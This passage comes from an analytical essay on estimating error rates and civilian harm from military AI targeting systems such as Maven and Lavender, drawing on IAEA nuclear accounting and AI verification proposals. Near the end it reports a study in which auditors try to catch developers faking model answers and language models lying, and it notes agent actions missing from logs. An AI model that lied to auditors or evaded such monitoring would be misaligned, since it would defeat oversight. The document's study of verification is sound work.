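Finding a comparison place without Maven is harder. Iraq and Syria won't work, because Maven was introduced there in the same month. Yemen is a better candidate, since Trump also loosened the rules for parts of it in 2017, but the comparison would require knowing whether and when Maven was used there.

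Operators are another possible cause. The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* describes a secret US investigation of a strike in April 2018, during the "after" period. The investigators blamed faulty intelligence and rushed, imprecise targeting by a team whose members considered themselves inexperienced. A before-and-after comparison would count those two deaths towards Maven's effect even if nobody had used Maven in the strike.

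#### Which strikes used Maven?

The Pentagon has not disclosed which of the 153 strikes Maven assisted. Suppose it assisted a share $a$ of them, and the others harmed civilians as often as strikes had before. For the overall share to reach 20%, the share of AI-assisted strikes that harmed civilians would have to be

$$14\% + \frac{6\%}{a}$$

That is 26% if Maven assisted half the strikes and 74% if it assisted a tenth. If it assisted fewer than about 7%, the formula gives more than 100%, so the AI-assisted strikes could not account for the whole difference. If the new rules alone would have raised the overall share to 25%, Maven made strikes safer.

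This calculation also misses any harm Maven caused by increasing the number of strikes, which may be more important. One of Maven's purposes is to find more targets and speed up decisions, and Shabibi notes that the rise in strikes fits that purpose. If Maven was responsible for 30 of the 89 additional strikes, and these were as deadly as the rest, about 15 people died because of it even if it never misidentified anything, and a comparison of harm per strike would not show those deaths.

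The number of strikes is partly an estimate. *Back Again* (2023) took 329 likely US air strikes in Somalia from Airwars' data and found that Africa Command had claimed 245 of them. The other 84 are in the data because someone else reported them, and people are probably more likely to report a strike that hurt civilians. If the command announced a different share of its strikes after 2017, the recorded share of harmful strikes could change even if the actual share stayed the same.

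Official casualty figures are no substitute. In 2019 Africa Command said that its 110 strikes since June 2017 had killed more than 800 "terrorists" and no civilians. Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International called this "just not plausible" (The Intercept, 2019). The command later admitted to the civilian deaths in April 2018.

#### What the study claims

The Intercept's headline, "When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose", correctly describes the timing. The article itself is more cautious. Shabibi argues that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and concedes that establishing AI's role in a large enough sample of cases is "nigh impossible". Both points are fair, but the data are also too weak to show that Maven did not reduce harm.

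Palantir, whose software brings Maven's data together, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. The Somalia figures do not support that either. Manson's book reports that the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10%. Those accuracy rates may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. "Detection accuracy" is also ambiguous. It could be low because a model misses most vehicles, which would lead to fewer strikes, or because it mistakes farm equipment for weapons, which could lead to wrong ones.

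### Barisha and al-Qaim

Attribution is sometimes easier for a single strike. If Manson's account of the 2019 attack near Barisha in Syria is right, the attack would probably not have happened without Maven, or at least not at that moment, because human observers had missed the vehicle. So Maven was a cause of the two deaths, although it detected the vehicle correctly. The US military rejected the claim of harm made by the survivor, Barakat, and never released the results of a second review that followed an investigation by the broadcaster NPR.

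Maven's role at Barisha took seven years to become public, so an analyst sorting strikes in 2020 would have classed this one as made without AI. Such mistakes make the two groups look more alike than they are. But if the strikes known to be AI-assisted are mainly ones that went wrong, AI-assisted strikes will look more dangerous than they are.

A more recent case suggests that the military may not be able to tell which of its own strikes involved AI. On the night of 2 February 2024, the US attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. In al-Qaim, a missile aimed at a parked car killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing beside it. Later that month Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify the targets. The military acknowledged killing al-Rawi and sent his family a letter of condolence.

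When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described. Central Command also found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in their estimate of collateral damage, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026). The law professor Jessica Dorsey concluded that the military was not keeping records of how it selected its targets.

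Some of the necessary records may exist elsewhere. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that the US agency that runs Maven has a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. If those labels stayed attached when a product became part of a target file, investigators could trace them. However, Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

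### Lavender's 10%

Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, has a published error rate of 10%. Anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that intelligence staff found this rate by checking a random sample by hand. They said that after this check, about two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to act on Lavender's output without examining the intelligence behind it.

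A random sample is the right way to measure a false discovery rate. If the sample contained 300 people, a measured rate of 10% would be consistent with a true rate between about 7% and 14%, allowing for sampling error alone. How the checkers decided who was a militant matters more. If they relied on the same phone data as Lavender, they would have repeated some of its mistakes, and the true rate would be higher than the measured 10%.

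The sample also covers the list at only one cut-off score, and the army reportedly lowered the cut-off on days without enough targets. Suppose 10% of the 20,000 people with the highest scores are not militants, and neither are 25% of the next 17,000. Lowering the cut-off to include both groups raises the error rate from 10% to 17%, even though the sample was accurate when staff drew it.

#### Errors after the flag

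*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides targeting into stages. Officials decide which groups of people they may lawfully attack, a person or system sorts individuals into those groups, and the military then identifies and locates each person. The 10% error rate covers only the sorting. A man correctly marked as a militant may have given his phone to a brother or son, and an officer told Abraham that attacks on the wrong person often happened this way. If 10% of the flags are wrong, and 10% of attacks on correctly flagged people hit someone else, 19% of attacks hit the wrong person (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

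The officers also said that the only human check on a junior target was to confirm that the voice on the phone was a man's, which took about 20 seconds. The army assumed that a flagged woman was a mistake because the militant groups' armed wings have no women, but this check could not catch a wrongly flagged man.

#### The army's denial

The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian, saying it uses no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", and said analysts must examine every target independently.

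Part of the army's denial is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre said the army had used a system in 2021 that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, which is a form of prediction. The dispute over human review is harder to settle. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the army does not appear to deny using technology to produce more targets, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

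Even if Lavender's error rate is exactly 10%, the harm depends heavily on human review. If 3,700 people were wrongly marked, independent checks that catch 80% of mistakes would leave 740 of them on the list. Checking only whether the voice is male would leave nearly all of them on the list if nearly all were men.

### Why the civilian share of deaths reveals so little

It is tempting to infer Lavender's error rate from the proportion of civilians among the dead, since a system that often picked the wrong people should leave more dead civilians. But most civilians who die in a strike on a home are bystanders, and they die whether or not the target was a militant. If each strike kills its target and $b$ bystanders, and a share $e$ of the targets are civilians chosen by mistake, the civilian share of deaths is

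$$\frac{b + e}{b + 1}$$

| Bystanders killed per strike | Civilian share with no errors | Civilian share with 30% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30% |
| 1 | 50% | 65% |
| 5 | 83% | 88% |
| 15 | 94% | 96% |

With five bystanders killed per strike, an error rate of 30% raises the civilian share of deaths by only five points, from 83% to 88%. An analyst who saw a share of 88% could not tell whether 30% of the targets were wrong or every target was right and strikes killed seven or eight bystanders each instead of five.

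The number of bystanders killed depends mostly on orders. Abraham's sources said that the army preferred to attack junior militants at home, often at night with their families present, and used unguided bombs on them to save expensive ones. They said the army at first allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, then lowered the limit to five and later raised it again. If every strike killed one correctly identified militant and the maximum number of civilians, civilians would make up 95% of deaths under a limit of 20 and 83% under a limit of five. The IDF denies setting such limits by category and says it assesses each strike individually.

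### Inferring combatants from age and sex

No public list identifies the combatants among Gaza's dead, so some researchers have estimated their number from the victims' ages and sexes. *Comparative analysis and evolution of civilian versus combatant mortality ratios* used this method for five conflicts between Israel and Gaza from 2008 to 2023. It assumed that all combatants were men aged 15 to 64, then repeated the analysis with an upper age limit of 49, since older men probably seldom fight.

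In a simplified version of the calculation, men of fighting age are a quarter of the population and 400 of every 1,000 dead. The other 600 deaths are spread over three quarters of the population, or 200 per quarter, so about 200 civilian men would have died if they faced the same risk as everyone else. The remaining 200 men, 20% of the dead, are the estimated combatants.

That estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal risk. If civilian men were one and a half times as likely to die as women and children, perhaps because more of them went out to find food or rescue neighbours, 300 of the dead men were civilians and only 100 were combatants. The five-conflict study's model fitted the deaths well for the three larger wars, but its results for 2012 and 2021 were very uncertain because few people died.

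*A demographic assessment of the impact of the war* compared the Gaza health ministry's list of the dead with three standard patterns that UN statisticians use for wars, earthquakes and genocides. Death rates for males and females differed much less than in the standard war pattern, and the list most closely matched the genocide pattern, especially below age 40. A small excess of male deaths could mean that few combatants died, but it could also result from a campaign that killed one militant and many relatives in each home. It therefore does not show how well the army chose its targets.

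The ages can be uncertain too. Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues had totals for only very broad age groups, so they estimated the finer age breakdown partly from deaths recorded between 2000 and 2022 and from the UN's standard patterns. An estimate of the number of combatants based on those results would therefore partly reflect earlier wars.

Even with perfect records, the method cannot detect the mistakes Lavender is accused of making. If the army removed women from the target list, everyone it attacked by mistake was male. Most would be of fighting age, and their deaths would add to the excess of men. If 60 of the 200 excess deaths in the example were civilians whom the system had wrongly marked, the method would still count all 200 as combatants.

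### The leaked Israeli database

A count of dead militants by name would avoid guessing from age and sex. In August 2025, +972 Magazine published figures from such a count in *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, having obtained them with Local Call and The Guardian. The figures come from an Israeli military intelligence database of 47,653 people whom the agency considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. In May 2025, the database listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then.

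| Militants killed | Total deaths | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|
| 7,330 (certain only) | 53,000 | 86% |
| 8,900 (certain and probable) | 53,000 | 83% |
| 20,000 (army chief's claim, January 2025) | 53,000 | 62% |
| 8,900 | 81,500 (if the ministry missed 35%) | 89% |

The database probably undercounts dead fighters, which would make the estimated civilian share too high. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the database leaves out militants whom the army could not identify by name and people who fought without belonging to either group. But the health ministry's count of all deaths is also too low, which makes the estimated civilian share too low. The 83% figure also assumes that all 8,900 militants are among the ministry's 53,000 deaths.

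The army's higher public claims are weaker evidence. A security source said that early in the war the figures came from commanders' reports of how many "terrorists" they had killed. A battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 dead Palestinians as terrorists, although an officer testified that all but two had been unarmed. The database links each militant it lists as certainly killed to a specific piece of intelligence. According to the analyst Muhammad Shehada, Hamas and Islamic Jihad officials privately gave a figure similar to the database's, about 6,500 dead members by December 2024.

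The army confirmed that the database exists. In its first reply, it did not dispute the figures, but three weeks later it asked to "rephrase" and called them incorrect, without explaining why.

If the database is right, the official ratio of one or two civilians per militant is badly wrong, but the database is still very little help in estimating how often Lavender was wrong. If all 53,000 people had died in strikes on individual targets, which is unrealistic, a civilian share of 83% would imply that almost no targets were misidentified if each strike killed five bystanders, about 16% if it killed four, and about 33% if it killed three. In fact, many people died in shelling, ground fighting and attacks on buildings that had nothing to do with Lavender.

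+972 Magazine obtained only the totals from the army's list, but the names would be much more useful. According to the sources, the army built the list from the militant groups' own documents, which would make it at least partly independent of Lavender's predictions. Someone with both the army's list and Lavender's could check how many of the people Lavender marked were also on the army's list.

### What data would isolate the error rate

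To measure Lavender's false discovery rate, an investigator would need a random sample of the people it marked, with each person's score and the date. Reviewers who could not see the scores would judge each case using evidence that Lavender had not used, such as the groups' membership records. With 300 cases and a rate near 10%, the margin of error would be between three and four percentage points. Sampling separately at each range of scores would show how the rate changed when officers lowered the cut-off. The investigator would also need a sample of unmarked residents to estimate how many militants Lavender missed.

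To determine whether an error by the system led to a death, the investigator would also need records of whether an analyst approved or rejected the flag, what evidence the analyst saw, whom the army tried to attack and who died. With these, the investigator could tell whether the death resulted from a wrong prediction, a borrowed phone, or an order that allowed 15 bystanders to die even though the prediction was correct.

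To tell whether AI made the army's targeting better or worse, an investigator would also need a sample of targets that people chose without the system, reviewed to the same standard, because human analysts make mistakes too. For Maven, the investigator would need to know which strikes it assisted, and whether it found the target or only confirmed one that people already had. Comparing assisted and unassisted strikes from the same month would hold the rules constant, but commanders might use AI mainly for the difficult cases. Periods when the system was down for technical reasons would make a fairer comparison, since a software fault is unrelated to how risky the next target is.

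Some of these records may never have existed. RUSI notes that, according to Abraham's report, the army stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants. If so, its files may show whom it meant to kill in those strikes but not whether that person died.

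## What arms-control verification offers

Even an investigator with access to an army's or a company's records has to consider that somebody may have altered them or left some out. Arms-control inspectors have long had this problem, because a state secretly building a weapon will try to hide it. The state declares what it has, and inspectors compare the declaration with their own evidence and act if the discrepancy exceeds a threshold set in advance.

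### Accounting for nuclear material

The most developed version belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian plants to weapons. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) sets out the procedure. The operator of a plant measures the material there at the start of a period, then adds what arrives and subtracts what leaves. At the end of the period the operator measures what is actually there. The difference is called material unaccounted for:

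$$\text{unaccounted for} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

A plant that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 900, ships 880 and ends with 110 has 10 kg unaccounted for.

This doesn't mean that anyone took 10 kg. Plutonium moves through a plant as liquid and powder, and every measurement of it is slightly off. Suppose each of the four figures has a standard error of 1%, which is 1, 9, 8.8 and 1.1 kg. If the errors are independent, their squares add up, and the standard error of the balance is

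$$\sigma = \sqrt{1^2 + 9^2 + 8.8^2 + 1.1^2} \approx 12.7 \text{ kg}$$

so a gap of 10 kg is unremarkable. (In practice the errors are partly related. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* explains that if the same instrument measures the opening and closing stock, its constant bias largely cancels out.) Inspectors typically investigate when the gap exceeds two or three times σ.

The IAEA expects a standard error of about 0.2% at uranium enrichment plants and 1% at plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel. It aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, which is difficult at a large plant with a 1% error. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) revisits a calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Rokkasho plant in Japan. Miller found that with one material balance a year, a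 loss would have to reach 246 kg for inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting it with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Miller's figure implies a σ of about 75 kg, from which one can work out how other alarm thresholds would perform.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Chance of catching an 8 kg loss | Chance of catching a 246 kg loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 kg (1.645σ) | 5% | 6% | 95% |
| 150 kg (2σ) | 2.3% | 2.9% | 90% |
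| 224 kg (3σ) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 61% |

At every threshold, a loss of 8 kg is hardly more likely to set off the alarm than no loss at all. Raising the threshold means fewer investigations of honest operators but lets larger thefts go undetected, and only better measurement can reduce both false alarms and missed thefts.

Drawing up the balance more often doesn't help detect slow theft. If someone takes a little every month, twelve monthly balances add up to the same total as one yearly balance, and Sandia National Laboratories cite proofs that no way of combining them beats a single test on that total. Frequent balances do reveal a sudden loss sooner and help show where it happened.

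#### After the alarm

A discrepancy is of little use if nobody has to resolve it. By 1994, a nuclear fuel plant at Tokai in Japan could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium. The operator believed that it was powder stuck inside the equipment, but could measure it only to within about 15%, or 10 kg, which is more than the 8 kg the IAEA wants to detect. The agency asked the operator to cut open the equipment, and the operator resisted until a campaign group made the gap public. After spending $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, the operator announced in November 1996 that the gap was below 10 kg.

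A leaking pipe at Thorp, a British plant, released solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The first sign of the leak appeared in the plant's nuclear material accounts in March 2005, before any safety instrument detected it. But the leak had begun eight months earlier, and staff took another month to confirm it. Lyman, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry, concludes that the IAEA is too reluctant to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations.

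### How many records to check

A balance can't reveal that an operator has removed plutonium if the books still list it. To detect this, inspectors have to open containers and compare the contents with the records. They can't open them all, so they choose some at random.

If a share $f$ of the records is false, the chance that $n$ random checks find at least one false record is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If 5% of the records are false, the chance of finding at least one false record in 45 checks is $1 - 0.95^{45}$, or about 90%. Under older safeguards definitions on the website of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), 90% is a "high" detection probability and 20% is a "low" one. Five checks are enough to reach 20%.

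The IAEA uses a version that allows for the size of the stock. For $N$ records, of which $D$ are false, and an acceptable chance $\beta$ of missing them all, the number to check is

$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/D}\right)$$

rounded up. The table applies it to 10,000 records with $\beta$ at 10%.

| False records | Share false | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 46 |
| 100 | 1% | 228 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2,057 |
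| 1 | 0.01% | 9,000 |

(The first row is one higher than the 45 above because the IAEA's formula is an approximation.) Random checks are very good at exposing widespread falsification but nearly useless against a single false record, so inspectors first have to decide what amount of cheating matters. If a store has 200 containers that each hold 2 kg of plutonium, a thief needs to empty four to get 8 kg, and inspectors have to check 88.

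The thief could instead take 2% from every container. Every container in a sample would then be missing material, but a quick test wouldn't show it. The IAEA therefore tests some of its sample with quick methods, which can detect an empty container, and some with precise methods, which can detect small losses. The operator of an AI system could likewise delete a few incriminating records or slightly alter many.

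Checking for fraud takes fewer records than measuring how much there is. An inspector who finds nothing wrong in 45 records can say with 90% confidence that fewer than 5% are false. If the inspector finds one false record among the 45, the declaration is wrong, but the share of false records could be from about 0.1% to 12%.

### Monitoring from a distance

Some checks don't require anyone to enter the country. Governments have long used satellites to count missiles and watch test sites, and the treaty banning nuclear test explosions has a worldwide network of sensors. The network measures shock waves in the ground and the sea, and picks up very low sounds and radioactive particles in the air. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, has certified 307 of 337 planned facilities. According to the CTBTO (2026), the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or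 more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and it detected all six tests that North Korea declared.

Because the network's detection threshold is known, the absence of a signal means there was probably no test above 500 tonnes, unless somebody muffled it. The network's results are less conclusive for smaller explosions. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test on 22 June 2020, which a US official put at a magnitude of about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The CTBTO confirmed that its sensors had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart that day, but they were too weak for it to determine the cause.

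China called the accusation "entirely unfounded". An on-site inspection might settle the question, but the treaty allows one only after it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications. VCDNP (2026), a briefing from a disarmament centre in Vienna, adds that the years since the event make checking harder. Washington alleges that China "decoupled" the explosion by setting it off in a cavity that muffles the shock. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (Singh, 2026) reports that the US set off conventional explosives underground on 30 September to get better at detecting such tests.

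AI errors produce no physical signal comparable to a shock wave. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that nothing similar exists for spotting the harmful outcomes of AI before they occur. Even afterwards, a wrongful denial letter reads the same whether software or a clerk made the decision. Satellites can help count an army's strikes, which improves the estimate of exposure, but they can't show which strikes AI assisted. Incident databases also have no known detection threshold, so if one lists no chatbot deaths for a country, there may have been none, or nobody there may have reported them.

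### How inspectors missed a programme in Iraq, and how governments imagined one

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited the declared facilities at Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear research centre twice a year. Thome (1992), a former IAEA official, writes that these facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. After the Gulf War, inspectors with far wider powers concluded that Iraq had been running an undeclared programme to enrich uranium with electromagnets, according to a 1991 IAEA report. Iraq's April 1991 declaration listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha. It left out enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Al Shargat and a weapons site at Al Atheer, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

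The inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but it was also incomplete because it left out secret work. No number of random checks on declared items would have found that work. States later agreed on an additional protocol, adopted in 1997, that gives inspectors more information and access. According to an article in the IAEA's magazine, the agency would have prevented most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha if it had had such powers in 1991. That is plausible for Tuwaitha, which inspectors were already visiting, but it is less certain that these powers would have prevented work at plants they didn't know about.

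In 2003, several governments made the opposite mistake. Hans Blix, who led the UN's search for chemical and biological weapons in Iraq, told the Security Council on 14 February that an Iraqi document suggested about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. He warned against concluding that the agent existed but said it might, according to a UN transcript. The United States had also presented signs that Iraq was cleaning up sites before inspections. Blix said this evidence could be interpreted differently, according to the UK's Iraq Inquiry.

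The invasion began the following month. In June, Blix reported that the inspectors had found no evidence of continued or resumed weapons programmes, and repeated that a long list of unaccounted-for items did not prove that those items existed (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003). The American-led teams that searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles.

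The 1,000 tonnes was a figure for material unaccounted for, but it had no standard deviation. At a plutonium plant, inspectors can test the instruments and work out how large a gap to expect from measurement error alone. Nobody could do that for the paperwork of Iraq's wartime army, so nobody could say whether a gap of 1,000 tonnes was surprising. The same caution applies to US Central Command's statement that it had "no way of knowing" whether AI had helped choose the target in al-Qaim. The statement revealed poor record-keeping, which is a problem in itself but not evidence that AI chose the target.

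### Checking declarations about AI

Material accounting is easier to apply to many AI systems than to plutonium, because decisions can be counted exactly. The IAEA likewise distinguishes items that can be counted from material that must be measured. For sealed items such as fuel assemblies, the balance should be zero, and any gap needs an explanation.

Suppose an insurer starts a month with 4,000 open requests for care and receives 50,000 more. It reports 43,000 approvals and 6,000 denials, and has 4,500 requests still open at the end.

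$$4{,}000 + 50{,}000 - 49{,}000 - 4{,}500 = 500$$

There are 500 requests missing. Patients may have withdrawn them, or the insurer may have turned them down without counting them as denials.

An insurer could leave a denied request out of both its receipts and its denials, and its books would still balance. The IAEA checks for similar omissions by matching the shipments one plant reports with the receipts another reports. A regulator could likewise match the requests hospitals report sending with those the insurer reports receiving.

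| Declared figure | Outside record to match it with | Innocent explanation for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Casualty recorders' incidents, satellite images of damage | Someone else carried out the strike |
| Denials | Patients' letters, hospitals' records of requests | The request never arrived |
| Miles driven | Odometer readings at vehicle inspections | The periods don't line up |

Even a short list compiled by outsiders can test a long declaration. If casualty recorders have documented 60 strikes and the army's log includes all of them, then by the rule of three the log is probably missing no more than 5% of similar strikes. The estimate may not hold for other strikes, because casualty recorders mostly hear about those that hurt civilians. In Somalia, an inspector would ask first about the likely American strikes that US Africa Command has not claimed.

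The next step is to draw logged decisions at random and have experts review them. The inspector has to choose the sample, and the operator must not be able to edit the log afterwards. One safeguard is for the operator to hand over a digital fingerprint of the log before the draw, a short code calculated from the file that would change if even one entry did. A few dozen decisions are enough to test whether the log is accurate, and a few hundred to estimate the error rate to within a few percentage points. Neither sample can contain a decision that nobody logged, and in Theodoro's tests 7% of the AI agents' actions were missing from every record.

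#### Keeping secrets

Operators will object that inspections expose their secrets, and arms control offers a good precedent for addressing this. A Cold War treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads with a detector. This caused little disruption and didn't require taking a missile apart.

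For a targeting system, reviewers with security clearances could examine 300 randomly chosen targets in a secure room and publish only how many were wrong. An insurer and a hospital could give their lists to a third party that releases only the number of mismatches. The public would have to trust the reviewers, so both the operator and its critics should help choose them.

### What recent proposals would verify

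Researchers have published many proposals since 2025 for verifying international agreements on AI. Most would check computing power, because the chips that train and run advanced models are physical objects that inspectors can count.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has three goals: locating computing power, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that the results of model evaluations are authentic. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which is modelled on chemical-weapons inspections, proposes combining readings from chips, cloud companies' usage logs and data-centre audits with challenge inspections, which a state can request at short notice if it suspects another of cheating. Challenge inspections are less useful in practice than they appear, since no state has ever requested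 one under the chemical-weapons treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification and discusses how to combine mechanisms so that they compensate for each other's weaknesses without creating new ones.

Several proposals concern hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) looks at ways to track all computing power above a set threshold, except consumer graphics cards. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that an exporting country could ask buyers at short notice to return randomly chosen chips, which a buyer who had smuggled them elsewhere could not do. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors could start visiting data centres now, though the visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of audit, designed to catch an operator who is deceiving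 the auditor, is not yet feasible.

Two other proposals come closer to observing what deployed systems do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes running classifiers on all user inputs and model outputs to detect banned research. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, this would inspire confidence only if it covered nearly all relevant computing clusters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a cluster, without requiring either side to trust the other's processors.

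| Proposal | What it would check | Computing power or behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* | Where exported chips are, who has them and what they do | Mostly computing power |
| *How to Catch a GPU* | Chips above a threshold | Computing power |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Data centres, chip factories and storage sites | Computing power |
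| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Chip use and cloud accounts | Computing power |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Large-scale development and deployment | Mostly computing power |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Chips, training runs and evaluation results | Mostly computing power |
| *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* | Data entering and leaving a cluster | Computing power, with some evidence of use |
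| *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* | Content of users' requests and models' replies | Behaviour |

An inspector who counted every chip a system uses would still learn almost nothing about its error rate. A system that scores a population for likely militants may need far less computing power than a leading chatbot. The fingerprints would be more useful, because an inspector who is shown a log of the system's outputs could check it against fingerprints recorded at the time to see whether entries are missing or altered. That would help establish how many decisions the system made, but not how many were wrong.

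Governments that won't accept verification sometimes agree to weaker measures. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists voluntary steps modelled on Cold War practice, such as crisis hotlines and sharing incident information. Shared reports could add to the outside lists, but they would contain only what each side chose to disclose.

### How much access does an audit need?

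In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tested what access an inspector should negotiate for by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's level of access to the model, the number of queries it could make and its size, which stood for computing power. At the lowest level of access, the auditor received only the model's answers. Higher levels added the model's numerical confidence and then its internal layers one by one, starting with the layer closest to the output.

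The first audit estimated the gap in how a model treated two groups, using 1,650 small models that the researchers had built. With a reasonably large auditor, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between average answers, so an auditor with enough answers already has the information needed.

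**Catching a faked answer.** In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes replied to a query with the model's answer to a different one. The score is the chance that the auditor finds a randomly chosen faked answer more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. Auditors who saw only the answers scored about 0.5 however many queries they made. On average, access to the model's confidence raised the score by 0.08, access to the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input raised it by 0.05.

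The third audit tested how well auditors could detect lies in the replies of four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Seeing one internal layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access scored 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and one layer scored 0.92. With both 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score was 0.98. However, these auditors had learned from only one kind of lie. Even with full access and the most data, they averaged 0.67 on other kinds, compared with 0.99 on the kind they had learned from.

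So an analyst who trusts the answers and wants to measure a rate should ask for more cases, while one who suspects faking should ask to see inside the model. But the second audit was harder than a real one need be, because its auditor had nothing to compare the answers with. If an insurer told an inspector that its software had approved a request, the inspector could detect the lie from the patient's denial letter, without any access to the model.

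The first two audits used small models trained on artificial data, and the third used a standard set of transcripts, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a targeting system. Goyal and colleagues also note that better auditing methods might achieve more with the same resources. Their auditors learned from examples that the researchers had labelled as honest or dishonest, and an inspector of a closed system would need a source of similar labelled examples.

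### Does verification depend on consent?

Nearly everything in this approach requires the inspected party's cooperation, so one can fairly object that it isn't auditing from outside at all. IAEA inspectors enter a plant because the state has signed an agreement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* likewise assumes that the chip owner cooperates. Airwars has no such agreement with the Israeli or American military, so it can't draw a random sample from a target list.

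Remote monitoring is a counterexample, since a state can't stop the shock of a large explosion from reaching sensors in other countries. But it is less useful for AI than for bombs. Satellites can find data centres and craters without anyone's permission, but an error inside a targeting system sends out no signal. The 2020 event also shows that remote monitoring may raise a question that only an inspection can answer.

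A better reply is that consent can be compelled. The UN Security Council imposed inspections on Iraq after its defeat in 1991. American regulators make driverless-car companies report crashes, and a court has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal analyses of nH Predict. Outside evidence often helps create this pressure, as it did at Tokai, where the operator gave in only after the public learned of the missing plutonium.

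Consent to inspection can also be a condition of trade. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states may supply nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons only if it is under IAEA safeguards, which include inspections. A police force or public health service could similarly refuse to buy an AI system unless the vendor keeps a complete log and lets independent reviewers sample it. This is much harder with a military, because it is both the buyer and the party with something to hide. If it refuses review, the bounds on the system's error rate remain as wide as those for unappealed insurance denials. Given the experience in Iraq, outsiders should be slow to treat that refusal as proof of a problem.
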